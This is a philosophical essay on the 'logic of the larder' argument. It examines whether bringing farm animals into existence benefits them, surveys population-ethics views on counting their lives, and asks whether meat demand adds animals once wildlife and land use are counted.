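It is less clear what the guardian is responding to. If preferring something "for the pig's sake" just means caring only about what is better for the pig, we have to understand "better for" before we can understand the guardian. If it means something broader, she may want things for the pig that don't benefit it. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz mention the example of a person who grieves at other people's suffering. Her grief may make her a better person, and we might want it for her own sake, but it isn't obviously good for her. They think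 the analysis could be informative even if it is circular.

Bykvist has a simpler explanation of the guardian's preferences. The guardian favours her charge's existence when its life is good for it and disfavours its existence when its life is bad for it. If the life would be terrible and the only way to prevent it is for her charge never to exist, she prefers that, as we might value a vaccine for the illness it prevents. Non-existence then has what Bykvist calls preventive value. When we say it would have been better if a hen in agony had never hatched, we can mean that this would have prevented the agony, without meaning that she would have been better off.

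Another objection is that an abstract state can be good or bad for a pig only if it is realised. The pig's living and its never existing can't both be realised, so we can't compare them as two things that happen to it. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply that this would rule out far too many comparisons. If a vet treats a pig's foot, the alternative of leaving it untreated is never realised, yet we can still say that the treatment was better for the pig than no treatment.

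A critic could answer that in the vet's case we compare two amounts of welfare, one with treatment and one without, whereas a pig that never exists has no amount to compare. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz anticipate this objection and reply that many philosophers derive amounts of goodness from judgements about what is better than what, rather than the other way round.

Bykvist (2015), in *Being and Well-Being*, revised Broome's argument so that it depends on whether a state *could make things better* for you, rather than whether it would be better for you if it happened. The revision helps his case because it ties value to the difference a state makes to someone. Greaves and Cusbert (2021), in *Comparing existence and non-existence*, suggest treating comparisons between existing and not existing as relations between possible lives, with no individual as one of the items compared. They think this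 neither requires nor rules out the claim that existing can be better than not existing.

Broome's argument isn't a proof, because one can consistently reject the step from "is worse" to "would have been worse". But a defender of the larder argument doesn't gain much by rejecting that step, because both sides agree that a good life is good for the pig that lives it and that a pig that never exists suffers no loss.

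### A benefit without a comparison

Derek Parfit thought that we could call existence a benefit without comparing the pig's life with its never having existed. In Appendix G of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argued that we can benefit a person by causing him to exist. We can judge a life to be worth living, or even "better than nothing", without implying that never existing would have been worse for that person. On Parfit's view, coming into existence can be good for someone but not better for him than never existing. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think he was needlessly cautious, because he also observed that once a person exists, we can refer to him when describing a world in which he never existed.

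This is the non-comparative benefit that McMahan allows, which Bykvist calls an "absolute benefit". A lottery winner who then leads a rich and fulfilling life benefits both absolutely and comparatively. A dying cancer patient whose treatment eases her pain without ending it benefits only comparatively, since her condition is still bad. A moderately rich man who loses some money suffers a comparative harm but may still be doing well. The pig's life is an absolute benefit to it but not a comparative one.

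One might object that the breeder could not benefit an animal that did not yet exist. Bykvist answers with Parfit's example of a man who leaves broken glass in the woods, where a child later steps on it. The man harms the child even if the child was born years after he left the glass.

Bykvist argues that even people who already exist can benefit from something that doesn't leave them better off than they would otherwise have been. Suppose I have to cause you severe pain and choose the least pain I can. I still harm you, although you wouldn't have been better off if I had done anything else. Similarly, if I give you an intense pleasure when my only alternative was to give you a greater one, I benefit you without making you better off.

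But people who make the larder argument usually also make the stronger suggestion that meat-eaters have done the pig a favour. A favour normally gives its recipient something they would otherwise have lacked. If nobody had bred the pig, it would have lacked nothing, because it wouldn't have existed.

This difference may affect how much the benefit should count. Bykvist notes that if creating and failing to create counted the same as helping and harming existing people, there would be no difference, as far as benefits go, between contraception and a late abortion. On a farm, breeding one pig fewer would likewise count the same as killing a healthy newborn piglet. If creation confers only an absolute benefit, we can say the living piglet has a stronger claim. Bykvist leaves open how much stronger. Until someone settles that, a defender can't assume that the +6 a breeder gives a new pig counts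 as much as 6 units of relief for a pig already in the barn.

### Denying that breeding benefits or harms

Tatjana Višak rejects even the non-comparative benefit. In *Killing Happy Animals*, she argues that bringing animals into existence does not benefit them and cannot compensate for killing others. On this view, to benefit an animal is to make it better off than it would otherwise have been. That requires comparing two welfare levels, and an animal that never exists has no welfare level. Breeding our pig therefore doesn't benefit it, however pleasant its life turns out to be.

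Višak argues from within utilitarianism, where the idea that one animal can replace another has been most influential. Suppose a pig at slaughter age could expect further years worth 10 units of welfare, and the new pig that takes its place will also have 10. On the total view, the new pig's 10 units make up for the loss. On the alternative, the prior-existence view, only the welfare of beings who will exist whatever we choose counts. The second pig will exist only if the farmer kills the first, so its 10 units don't count, and the killing is a loss of 10 that nothing makes up for. Once the second pig is alive, its own future counts when the farmer decides whether to kill it.

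If a benefit requires two welfare levels, a harm presumably does too. A farmer who breeds a hen for a cage in which her life will total −6 would then do her no harm by breeding her, which is an uncomfortable consequence of denying the benefit. A similar case led Peter Singer to doubt his early rejection of the larder argument. He had called it nonsense to think we could benefit a non-existent being. But most people agree that conceiving a child, knowing its life would be short and painful, would harm the child, and he thought that if we can harm a child by conceiving it, surely we can benefit one too.

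Arrhenius and Rabinowicz describe a larger case that can be adapted to a farm. A farmer can fill a new barn either with hens that will have excellent lives or with the same number of different hens that will live in torment. Nobody else is affected. If one outcome can be better than another only by being better for some individual, and existing can never be better or worse for anyone than not existing, then filling the barn with the happy hens is no better than filling it with the tormented ones. Hardly anyone could believe this. Most philosophers respond by accepting that an outcome can be better without being better for anyone. Višak's denial that breeding benefits animals doesn't by itself rule out this response, but a utilitarian who then counts the happiness of new hens is again committed to the total view and replacement.

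A supporter of Višak can argue that caging a hen harms her, because she is an existing animal from the moment she hatches, and keeping her in the cage is worse for her than letting her out. The farmer harms her every day he closely confines her, even if he didn't harm her by breeding her. He could also foresee that he would owe her better treatment and wouldn't provide it, which is a reason not to hatch her. This argument covers cages and rough handling, but not suffering that comes from the body a hen was born with, since nobody could have given that hen a different one.

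The supporter could also accept the conclusion and condemn breeding miserable hens for some reason other than harm to them, such as the farmer's cruelty. This seems too weak to me. Hatching a hen into agony is surely wrong because of the agony, and the farmer's character matters because he was willing to cause it. Heikkinen (2025), in *Can We Eat Animals Whose Existence Depends on It?*, also finds Višak's position hard to defend, given how strongly we feel that some lives are worse than not existing.

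### Reasons against misery and reasons for happiness

Many people who blame a farmer for breeding a miserable hen don't blame vegetarians for failing to breed happy ones. They think the misery in a new life is a reason not to create it, but the happiness in it is no reason to create it. Philosophers call this pair of judgements the asymmetry. It is a problem for the larder argument, which needs the happiness of new animals to count in favour of breeding them. But the asymmetry itself needs a justification, because it seems to treat equal amounts of happiness and misery by different rules.

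Jan Narveson, one of the first to write about the ethics of population, argued in 1967 that nobody's happiness increases when a happy child is born, because the child isn't happier than it was before. He later defended the view that we can harm people by creating them but can't benefit them. This difference looks arbitrary as a claim about harms and benefits. If the hen's harm doesn't depend on comparing her with a hen who doesn't exist, the pig's benefit needn't depend on that kind of comparison.

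The asymmetry is more plausible as a claim about complaints, on which an act is wrong only if someone would have a complaint against it once it was done. The miserable hen will have a complaint against the farmer if he hatches her, but nobody will have one if he doesn't breed the happy pig. The hen's complaint has to rest on how bad her life is in itself, because she can't complain that she is worse off than she would have been. We therefore have to accept non-comparative harm and, with it, I think, non-comparative benefit, so the happy pig's life is good for it. The asymmetry is then about whether this good gives anyone a reason to breed the pig.

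Johann Frick compares creating lives to making promises. If you make a promise, you have a reason to keep it, but you have no reason to make promises so that more will be kept. Likewise, he argues, we have a reason to make sure that any creature we bring into existence fares well, but no reason to bring creatures into existence so that more of them will fare well. The comparison suits the case of a farmed pig, since the farmer who breeds it acquires a duty to treat it well, and breeding it doesn't justify treating it badly. But people who already think that a happy life is worth adding to the world won't accept the comparison. To them, a happy life is valuable in itself, whereas a kept promise is valuable mainly because somebody made the promise.

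David Benatar takes the most extreme position, that coming into existence is always a serious harm. He argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys that absence, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives somebody. Never existing therefore has an advantage over any life that contains pain, and no disadvantage. His view would defeat the larder argument, since breeding would harm even the best-kept pig. But it would also mean that coming into existence harms a person whose only pain in a long, happy life is a stubbed toe. His argument also depends on giving the absence of pain a value that the absence of pleasure lacks, which anyone who doubts the asymmetry will doubt too.

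Every defence of the asymmetry has to account for ordinary lives, which mix good and bad. Our pig's life contains 10 units of good and 4 of bad. If bad experiences count against creating it and good ones count for nothing, there is a reason not to breed the pig and no reason to breed it, even though its life is worth living. The same would be true of almost every human child. A common solution is to let the good in a life cancel the bad, without counting any surplus as a reason to create that life. The pig's bad experiences then no longer rule out breeding it, and the remaining 6 units of good don't make breeding it a requirement. This gives the answer most people want, but the solution would be more convincing if we had an independent explanation of why good should stop counting once it has cancelled the bad.

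### Lamey's condition on good choices

Andy Lamey offers a principle that would produce such a result and applies it directly to farm animals. In *The Logic of the Larder*, a chapter of his book *Duty and the Beast*, Lamey (2019) proposes that an outcome is morally good only if failing to bring it about would be bad for someone. By "morally good" he means either obligatory or supererogatory (good beyond what duty requires).

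It isn't bad for anyone if the happy pig is never bred, so breeding it isn't a morally good choice. A farmer's refusal to hatch the miserable hen can still be morally good, because hatching her would be bad for her. In the book's *Introduction*, Lamey concludes that vegetarians don't pass up any morally good choice by not creating food animals. So the larder argument can't show that we ought to eat meat for the animals' sake, or even that doing so would be generous.

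Lamey's principle has to use "bad for" flexibly. Suppose you give a cheerful, comfortable friend an unexpected present. This seems good and beyond duty, but without the present your friend would still have been cheerful and comfortable. Not giving it would have been bad for her only in the comparative sense that she would have had less. The case of the miserable hen needs the non-comparative sense, unless we accept that existing can be worse for her than not existing. The principle can cover both cases if being bad for someone in either sense is enough. A defender of the larder argument will then say that being *good* for someone in the non-comparative sense should also be enough to make a choice good.

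Christopher Bobier, in a review of *Duty and the Beast*, suggests that the principle would make abortion bad for someone, the future person, although Lamey elsewhere denies that his view makes abortion impermissible. I don't think this follows, because the principle doesn't specify for whom an outcome is bad. If an abortion means a certain person never exists, Lamey can treat that person as he treats the pig that nobody breeds. The objection works only if the fetus is already someone who can lose a future, and that is a separate dispute.

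Lamey would permit people to create and eat animals engineered to grow to full size and then die painlessly on their own, so that nobody had to kill them. He adds that it would be speciesist to allow this while forbidding the creation of similarly modified humans whose organs we could use for transplants. Nobody can currently make such animals, and he thinks they will probably remain science fiction.

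### What each position leaves of the larder argument

If Arrhenius and Rabinowicz are right, a defender can say in the full comparative sense that our pig is better off for having come into existence. But he must also accept the guardian's other preferences. She prefers the +6 life to no life, and the +20 life, in which someone keeps the pig well into old age, to both. So when the farmer comes to slaughter the pig at six months, she prefers that he let it live.

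On Parfit's and McMahan's views, a defender can say that the pig's life is good for it and that its breeder made this good possible, but not that vegetarians make things worse for pigs by not wanting bacon. If he also accepts the asymmetry or Lamey's principle, the pig's good life gives nobody a reason to buy pork. Breeding a well-kept pig may still be permissible, since these views about creation don't rule it out, but the miserable hen's suffering counts against breeding her.

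Višak's position rules out the claim that farming benefits the animals, but eating them may still be permissible. Heikkinen, who goes on to argue against eating meat, thinks the best version of the argument for it doesn't need to claim a benefit. It can rest on the weaker principle that an animal has no complaint against an act that causes it to exist if its existence is not worse than non-existence. He points out that if creation neither harms nor benefits an animal, as Višak holds, it doesn't make the animal worse off.

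This applies to the pig, but if existence can never be worse than non-existence, it applies equally to the hen in agony. A defender who wants to exclude her can't just say that her life is "not worse than nothing". He has to say either that existing is worse for her than never existing or that her life is bad for her in itself. Heikkinen accepts that a life can be worse than non-existence. If we accept either judgement about the hen, it is hard to see why we shouldn't accept the matching one about a pig with a good life.

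## Whether adding animals makes the world better

Defenders of the impersonal version of the larder argument claim only that a world with a contented pig is better than the same world without it, even though nobody would have missed the pig. They can therefore leave aside whether existence benefits the pig.

Peter Singer at first rejected such comparisons, siding with Salt in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Influenced by Derek Parfit's work on choices that determine who will exist, he changed his mind while writing *Practical Ethics* (1979).

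### The case for counting those who never exist

In *Taking Life*, a chapter from the third edition of *Practical Ethics*, Singer (2011) describes one of Parfit's cases. Two women are planning to have a child. The first is three months pregnant when her doctor finds a defect in the fetus that will make the child's life significantly worse, though still worth living. A pill with no side effects would cure it. The second woman isn't pregnant yet. If she conceives within three months, her child will have the same defect and no treatment will help, but if she waits, her child will be healthy. The first woman doesn't take the pill, and the second doesn't wait.

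Singer thinks both women act wrongly, and equally so if waiting was no harder than taking the pill. The first woman's child can complain that the pill would have made her better off. The second woman's child has no such complaint, because waiting would have produced a different child, from a different egg and sperm. Since this child's life is worth living, her mother hasn't harmed her by having her. Singer concludes that the mistake must have something to do with the better life the other child would have had. That means giving weight to the welfare of someone who never exists, which Salt had forbidden.

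For readers who are unsure about the two women, Singer adds a larger case. If rich countries keep burning the cheapest fuel, people some centuries from now will have much worse lives, though still worth living. Energy policy also changes who meets whom, so a greener policy would lead to different people being born. Nobody in the warmer world could say that the greener policy would have been better for them. Singer still thinks burning the cheap fuel would be wrong. He replies "But why not?" to Salt, who had told his readers never to argue "from the abyss of the nonexistent".

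These cases are a serious problem for the prior-existence view, but they don't establish the total view. The second woman will have one child either way, so she is choosing between a worse life and a better one, whereas a farmer deciding whether to breed a pig is choosing between a life and no life. In a published comment on Singer's chapter, Leslie Francis similarly doubts that our reason for leaving later people a decent world is that bringing more people into existence is valuable.

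### Four ways to count a hundred pigs

To decide about the empty sty, we need a rule for comparing populations of different sizes, and there are four main candidates. Let w be the total welfare in one individual's life.

- The total view adds up w for everyone.
- The average view adds up w for everyone and divides by the number of individuals.
- The critical-level view adds up w − c for everyone, where c is the critical level, the welfare a new life must exceed before adding it makes the world better.
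- The prior-existence view adds up w only for those who will exist whatever we choose.

Suppose the world has 900 individuals whose welfare averages +10, and a farmer can add 100 animals without affecting the others. With a critical level of 8, the rules give these results.

| Rule | 100 pigs at +6 | 100 pigs at +20 | 100 hens at −6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | +600 | +2,000 | −600 |
| Critical-level view | −200 | +1,200 | −1,400 |
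| Average view | average falls to 9.6 | average rises to 11 | average falls to 8.4 |
| Prior-existence view | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pigs at +6 make this world better only on the total view. The prior-existence view gives them no weight, but it also gives none to the hens' misery. A supporter of the prior-existence view could add a rule that bad new lives count and good ones don't, but this is the asymmetry again, and it needs its own defence.

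On the average view, the value of breeding pigs depends on how well off everyone else is. If the other 900 individuals averaged +2, breeding the same pigs at +6 would improve the world by raising the average to 2.4. But the happiness of strangers in another country seems irrelevant to whether a pig's life is worth adding. The view gives a worse result in a world where everyone suffers. If the 900 averaged −10, adding 100 hens at −6 would raise the average to −9.6, so breeding hens into miserable lives would count as an improvement.

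The critical-level view comes from the economists Blackorby and Donaldson, whose *Social criteria for evaluating population change* (1984) derived a family of such rules from axioms. Setting c at zero gives the total view. If c is positive, adding a pig whose life is good for it can still make the world worse. Adding ten hens at −10 scores −180, while adding a hundred pigs at +6 scores −200, so it would be better to add ten miserable hens than a hundred contented pigs. Philosophers call this the sadistic conclusion. The average view has the same implication, because the hens would lower the average in our example only to about 9.8, and the pigs would lower it further.

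No rule for judging whether adding animals makes the world better has won general acceptance. Singer wrote in 2011 that most philosophers had not yet found even a tolerably satisfactory view, and in *Animal Economics* (2025) the economist Nicolas Treich still lists population ethics among the field's conceptual challenges.

### Replaceability

The total view allows one animal to replace another, and Singer compares animals on this view to receptacles for something valuable. If one breaks, nothing is lost as long as its contents end up in another. He warns against taking the metaphor too seriously, because pleasure can't exist without a conscious being the way a liquid can exist without a jug.

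Suppose a barn has room for one pig at a time. One pig could live there for ten years, with a welfare total of +20, or a farmer could raise 20 pigs in turn over the same period, slaughtering each at six months with a total of +6. On the total view, the 20 short lives are better, by 120 to 20. On the critical-level view with c at 8, the one long life is better, by 12 to −40. On the prior-existence view, it is also better to keep the first pig alive once it is born.

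These numbers are invented, and if the long life were worth +200, it would be better on the total view too. On that view, the better option is the one in which the place in the barn produces more welfare over the years, however many animals that takes. The critical-level view in effect subtracts 8 units for each new life, which favours fewer and longer lives.

Singer has tried several ways to limit replaceability. He once suggested applying the total view to animals that aren't self-conscious and the prior-existence view to beings that are. According to *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable* (2009), he dropped this suggestion in the second edition of *Practical Ethics*.

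In the third edition, he compares creating a preference to entering a debit in a ledger, and satisfying it to cancelling the debit. We don't make ourselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water to drink. On this view, a new pig that gets everything it wants only brings the ledger back to zero, so its satisfied preferences can't make up for anything an earlier pig lost. But even the happiest human life includes some unsatisfied preferences, so the view also implies that every life leaves at least a small debit and that it would have been better if none of us had been born.

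To avoid this conclusion, Singer adds a second kind of value that doesn't depend on preferences. He asks us to imagine a universe with no conscious beings and another in which sheep graze, play, reproduce and die quickly without suffering. He finds it obvious that the universe with the sheep is better, but doubts that any argument would persuade someone who denied it. The impersonal version of the larder argument relies on a similar claim. But Singer admits he can't say how to weigh this value against preferences when they conflict, so we can't use his judgement about the sheep to work out how much a farm's good lives count against other things.

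Replaceability also applies to some human beings. Singer imagines parents who have each child cloned, with the clone's genes modified so that its mind never develops beyond an infant's. The clones live happily until surgeons kill them painlessly and use their organs to save the people they were cloned from. The organ sales pay for the next generation of clones. If Buddhists refused to take part, a modern Leslie Stephen could tell them that the clone "has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for organs". Anyone who thinks a pig farm improves the world by adding good lives should think the same of this clone farm, unless they favor the clones simply for being human.

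### How many animals, and how well kept

In *Pigs and Guinea Pigs* (1992), Blackorby and Donaldson applied their critical-level view to farming. Economists had usually treated animals as resources, but this model includes the animals' own welfare in what society should maximise. As Carlier and Treich (2020) describe it in *Directly Valuing Animal Welfare in (Environmental) Economics*, the model counts human and animal welfare equally. People eat either grain or animals, and the animals eat grain too. Feeding the animals more grain than they need to survive makes them better off, but it doesn't improve the meat and leaves people worse off.

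Depending on the circumstances, the best outcome in this model may be that people eat a lot of meat and keep the animals at the minimum level of welfare, or that everyone is vegetarian and there are no farm animals. Blackorby and Donaldson conclude that even when it is acceptable to raise animals for food, an unregulated market produces too many of them. A tax on meat would reduce the number, but farmers would still spend as little as possible on the animals that remained. Blackorby and Donaldson therefore think that farm animals also need "bills of rights" that directly regulate their treatment. So people's willingness to buy an animal's meat doesn't show that adding the animal makes the world better.

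Espinosa and Treich (2020), in *Animal welfare*, use a simpler version to ask what happens as society cares more about animals. A planner chooses x, the number of animals eaten per person, and a, the amount spent on each animal's living conditions. The planner maximises

u(x) − ax + αxv(a)

Here u(x) is the benefit people get from eating the animals, ax is the cost of keeping them, and v(a) is each animal's welfare. The weight α runs from 0, at which animal welfare doesn't count, to 1, at which a unit of it counts as much as a unit of human welfare.

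The planner first decides how much to spend on each animal, spending more until the last unit of money adds only one unit of weighted welfare, so that αv′(a) = 1. This amount rises with α and doesn't depend on the number of animals. The planner then adds animals until the benefit to people from one more, plus its weighted welfare, equals the cost of keeping it, so that u′(x) + αv(a) = a. From this, Espinosa and Treich show that giving animals more weight increases their number if their welfare is positive and reduces it if negative.

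Giving animals more weight (a higher α) also improves their conditions, so the number of animals often falls at first and then rises. In one example, u and v both equal one plus the natural logarithm. When α is 0.1, the planner provides about 4.3 animals per person, each with a welfare of −1.3. The number falls to 2.7 when α is about 0.37 and welfare is zero, then rises to about 10.5 when α is 0.9 and welfare is +0.9. As α approaches 1, the number grows without limit.

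Espinosa and Treich compare this last result to Parfit's repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives. But the animals in their example have lives that are better than barely worth living, because their welfare rises towards +1, the point at which spending more on each animal stops being worthwhile. The number of animals grows without limit because at α = 1 each animal's welfare fully covers the cost of keeping it, and people in the example never get tired of meat. If people's appetite for meat had a limit, the number of animals would too.

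The model assumes that all animals are the same, that raising more of them doesn't change the cost of keeping each one, and that kinder treatment doesn't make meat more attractive. It uses the total view, and Espinosa and Treich say that a critical level would make no qualitative difference. The general pattern does stay the same, but a critical level changes how high an animal's welfare must be for adding it to count as an improvement. With a critical level of 8, a planner who gave more weight to pigs with a welfare of +6 would want fewer of them.

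Kuruc and McFadden (2021), in *Monetizing the Externalities of Animal Agriculture*, also count climate damage. In their formula, the value of adding an animal is its annual welfare above the critical level times its lifespan, minus the harm its emissions do to people. The 100 pigs at +6 would therefore add less than 600 once we counted their emissions. Kuruc and McFadden set the critical level at zero, which gives the total view, partly because that view is the most favorable to adding lives that aren't very good. If a farm makes the world worse on the total view, it makes the world even worse under a positive critical level. The average view can be more favorable than the total view, but only in a world where average welfare is already low.

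### Vast numbers of barely happy animals

If every life worth living makes the world better, there seems to be no reason to stop adding such lives. A hundred pigs with a welfare of +20 each have a combined welfare of 2,000, and 2,001 pigs with a welfare of +1 each have a combined welfare of 2,001. On the total view, the second group is better, although every pig in it has a life barely worth living. In *Salt of the Earth*, Singer (1990) asked whether the same reasoning would oblige people to have as many children as possible if the environment could support them.

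The problem is worse when we include animals, because many small ones can live on what supports one large one. Singer warns defenders of meat that, unless they can find a reason to prefer happy people to happy animals, their argument implies replacing almost all human beings with a much larger number of smaller happy animals. *Utilitarianism and Nonhuman Animals* suggests that small animals like ants might matter more in total than large ones. Treich puts the number of insects at around a billion billion, and Carlier and Treich report that there were 967 million farmed pigs in 2017. If insects have welfare, and an insect's life is worth a millionth of a pig's, then the lives of all insects are together worth about a thousand times as much as those of all farmed pigs.

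One reply is that barely happy animals are usually a wasteful way to produce welfare, because it takes feed and shelter just to bring an animal's welfare up to zero. Suppose a farmer has 1,200 sacks of feed. A pig needs 10 sacks for a life at +1, 12 for a life at +6 and 30 for a life at +10. The farmer can have 120 pigs with a total welfare of 120, 100 pigs with 600, or 40 pigs with 400. On the total view, the herd of 100 is best, even though the farmer could keep 120. This is a good answer to the charge that the total view always recommends crowding. But the total view still favours insects over pigs if they produce more welfare from the same feed, and it still ranks the 2,001 pigs above the 100 in the earlier example.

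The critical-level view does change that ranking. With a critical level of 8, the 2,001 pigs at +1 score −14,007 and the 100 pigs at +20 score +1,200. A similar problem arises just above the critical level, since 12,001 pigs at +8.1 score slightly more than the 100 pigs at +20. But this is less troubling, because a life at +8.1 isn't close to worthless. A defender of the larder argument who adopts this view has to show that farm animals' lives are above the critical level, which is harder than showing that they are worth living.

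He could also accept that the larger population is better but deny that anyone has a duty to create it. Most people think this about having children. But then the value of extra lives doesn't give us a duty to buy bacon either. Someone who thinks eating meat is permissible can give this reply, but Hanson can't, because he concluded that eating vegetables is immoral.

Some philosophers, such as Torbjörn Tännsjö, accept the repugnant conclusion. Espinosa and Treich surveyed people's views in *Fairness Judgments About Animals*, and the overall pattern of answers fitted neither the repugnant conclusion nor the asymmetry. A survey can't establish which view is correct, but this result makes both harder to defend as common sense.

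The most natural response is that happy people are worth more than happy mice. Singer thinks this defeats the case for meat, because most farmland can support more people if we use it to grow crops for them instead of raising animals. A defender of meat could answer that nobody is trying to fill the planet with people, so using land for pigs doesn't keep anyone from being born. But then he isn't trying to fill it with good lives either, so he needs another reason to want the extra pigs. Singer makes an exception for land suitable only for pasture. Sheep there could add good lives without taking food from people, but most pigs and chickens eat crops grown on land that could feed people directly.

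## Whether demand for meat increases the number of animals

Salt thought breeders supply animals "precisely in proportion" to demand. He was right that fewer customers mean fewer farm animals, but the proportion is rarely exact. A farm also changes how many wild animals can live on the land it uses.

In *Why Meat is Moral, and Veggies are Immoral*, Hanson (2002) argues that farmers slaughter nearly all the animals they raise whatever the demand, so today's sales affect only how many they raise next. If shoppers buy less pork, fewer pigs are born, and those that are born don't live any longer.

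Hanson assumes that shoppers who don't buy pork still spend about as much on food, so there are fewer pig farms, more asparagus farms and about the same amount of farmland. Wild animals can't range freely on either kind of farm, so he thinks the real choice is between pigs and asparagus plants. Because he judges that most farm animals have lives worth living, he concludes that buying the pork does more good.

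### From the purchase to the farm

When someone buys more pork, the price rises slightly and other people buy a little less. Suppose that for each 1% rise in price, farmers produce s% more and shoppers buy d% less. An extra kilo of demand then raises production by s/(s + d) kilos. If s is 2 and d is 1, someone who buys three extra kilos causes farmers to produce two more and other shoppers to buy one less. Over several years, farmers have time to build barns and enlarge their breeding herds, so the increase in production is closer to three kilos.

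If buying pork raises its price and leads some other people to switch to chicken, it adds chickens as well as pigs. Because chickens are so much smaller, it could add more chickens than pigs.

Buying a single packet of meat usually makes no difference to the number of animals raised, because shops order by the case and farmers fill barns with thousands of animals at once. But if a shop orders another case of 20 packets after every 20 sales, each purchase has a one in 20 chance of triggering an order for 20 packets, which averages one packet per purchase. So the size of the market doesn't make a customer's expected effect zero.

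The number of animals added by demand for meat depends mainly on the product. farmdoc daily, an agricultural economics publication from the University of Illinois, uses slaughter weights of 1,100 pounds for a steer and 6.9 pounds for a broiler, a chicken raised for meat, so about 160 broilers weigh as much as one steer. The range is much wider across all animal foods. Ulrich (2025), in *Re Consider The Lobster*, finds that the protein obtained per animal life varies by a factor of more than 100,000, counting breeding animals and animals used as feed.

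Counting lives can be misleading, however, because a broiler lives for about seven weeks and a steer for well over a year. If welfare builds up over time, it is better to count animal-years (one animal alive for one year). The 160 broilers live for about 21.5 animal-years in total, compared with perhaps 1.5 for the steer. Chicken still adds more animal life than beef, but by a factor of about 14 instead of 160.

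Chickens also make up most of the totals. According to *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025), the United States has almost 1.8 billion livestock animals at any given time, 1.5 billion of them chickens. *The Anthropocene by the Numbers* (2021) gives worldwide figures of about 25 billion poultry and 1.5 billion cattle. Hanson is right about this part of the argument, since demand for meat, eggs and milk keeps billions of farm animals in existence.

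### Whether the amount of farmland stays the same

Hanson's weakest assumption is that replacing meat with vegetables leaves the amount of farmland unchanged. The price of food is a poor guide to how much land it takes, so spending the same on asparagus as on pork may not use the same amount of land. Animals turn only part of their feed into meat, so producing a given amount of food from animals usually takes more land than producing it from plants. Meat, dairy and egg production occupies 38% of the world's habitable land and 78% of its agricultural land, according to *Environmental sustainability of food production and consumption*, a review for the 2023 Nordic Nutrition Recommendations. Feed crops take up 43% of cropland.

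Hanson anticipates part of this objection, arguing that changes in food spending only weakly affect the amount of farmland because farmers can use the land for other things, such as growing corn for ethanol. This is true of some land, since lower demand for feed makes land cheaper and attracts other users. But they probably wouldn't take all of it, including remote pasture. The Nordic review identifies cattle farming as the largest direct cause of deforestation and soy production as the third largest, and 76% of soy goes to animal feed. Less demand for meat would probably leave more forest standing.

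The amount of land needed to produce a kilo of meat also changes. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Shrinking Footprint of American Meat* reports that American consumption of beef, pork and poultry grew from 15.3 million tons in 1969 to 23.7 million in 2010, while the US cropland used to produce it shrank by almost 0.8% a year. Farmers had become more efficient and people's tastes had shifted. Old estimates of how much land meat uses therefore need updating. But these figures don't show that eating more meat saves land, because with the same improvements, farmers would have needed even less land to produce less meat.

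### Matheny and Chan's count

In *Human Diets and Animal Welfare: the Illogic of the Larder* (2005), Jason Gaverick Matheny and Kai Chan argued that many farm animals probably don't have lives worth living, and that raising others prevents a significant number of wild animals from existing. Even if neither were true, they added, the resources that go into animal products could instead bring many more animals into existence.

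For each product, they compared the animal-years lived on the farm with the wild animal-years lost on the land used to raise the animals and grow their feed. Their sources included US slaughter and crop statistics, a review of British mammal populations and research on how converting habitat to farmland affects birds. For the sake of argument, they assumed that farmed and wild animals all have good lives, and they gave every animal equal weight, however simple its brain.

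Matheny and Chan first counted only mammals and birds. By that count, producing beef and pork eliminated more animal-years in the wild than it added on farms. Producing chicken added more than it eliminated, because chickens are small and need relatively little land. When Matheny and Chan also counted other animals, they concluded that growing feed for livestock reduces the total number of animals.

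An example with invented figures for land and wildlife shows how this can happen. Suppose that in a year a steer needs two hectares for pasture and feed, and 160 broilers need a tenth of a hectare. Suppose also that farming a hectare removes 20 wild mammals and birds and 1,000 reptiles and amphibians.

| Animal-years | One steer | 160 broilers |
|---|---|---|
| Added on the farm | +1.5 | +21.5 |
| Wild mammals and birds lost | −40 | −2 |
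| Net change, mammals and birds only | −38.5 | +19.5 |
| Reptiles and amphibians lost | −2,000 | −100 |
| Net change, all four groups | −2,038.5 | −80.5 |

The result for beef is negative whether or not frogs and lizards are counted, while the result for chicken depends on whether they are. Farmdoc daily calculates the land needed for a real product by converting everything an animal eats in its lifetime into the acreage needed to grow it. For cattle and pigs, it includes a share of what the breeding animals eat. It leaves this out for broilers because a hen lays hundreds of eggs, so the feed per egg is negligible.

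The wildlife figures are much harder to establish. Farmland has wild animals too, so they have to be compared with the animals that would live there if it weren't farmed. Cropland produces roughly half as much plant matter per square metre as temperate forest and a third as much as tropical rainforest, and people and livestock take much of it. Clearing a forest to grow feed should therefore leave less for wild animals to eat. But temperate grassland is about as productive as cropland, so ploughing it may change the number of wild animals much less, and could even increase the number of insects.

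Cattle also differ in how much cropland they need. *Framework for integrating animal welfare into life cycle sustainability assessment* reports that 27% of the world's cattle and buffalo live entirely on pasture. Those animals eat 1.1 kilos of concentrated feed for each kilo of beef, compared with 4 kilos in industrial systems. A steer raised on natural grassland could therefore have a very different effect on the number of animals than one raised on cleared rainforest, even if both produce the same amount of beef.

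Hanson also replies that even if farming reduces the amount of wild land, farms are more efficient at producing "higher" animals like pigs and cows from a given area. The global figures support him if we measure animals by weight, because livestock outweigh wild land mammals and birds by about 30 to 1, according to *The Anthropocene by the Numbers*. But wild animals are far more numerous. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) conservatively estimates that there are 100 billion wild mammals, similar or greater numbers of birds, reptiles and amphibians, and at least 10 trillion fish. Hanson therefore needs a theory of animal minds that justifies counting a cow for much more than a vole. Such a theory may be defensible, since a cow has a far larger brain.

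Farming crops also kills animals directly, through ploughing, harvesting and pesticides. Anthropocene Magazine (2018) reports that the philosophers Bob Fischer and Andy Lamey arrived at a figure of 7.3 billion wild animals killed by plant agriculture, which would be in the same range as the toll from industrial animal farming. But Fischer and Lamey called it "dubious" to generalize from the studies behind the figure, because these covered only certain species and harvesting methods. Deaths are also a poor measure of how many animals exist. If a harvester kills half the mice in a field and the survivors' young replace them by spring, the field has as many mice as before.

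### Which claim the wild animals affect

Matheny and Chan's count is a serious problem for the claim that meat makes the world better by adding animals. On the total view, the pig's +6 has to be weighed against the welfare of every animal that would have lived on its land. If the pig prevents 40 wild animals from existing, each with a life worth +1, total welfare falls by 34.

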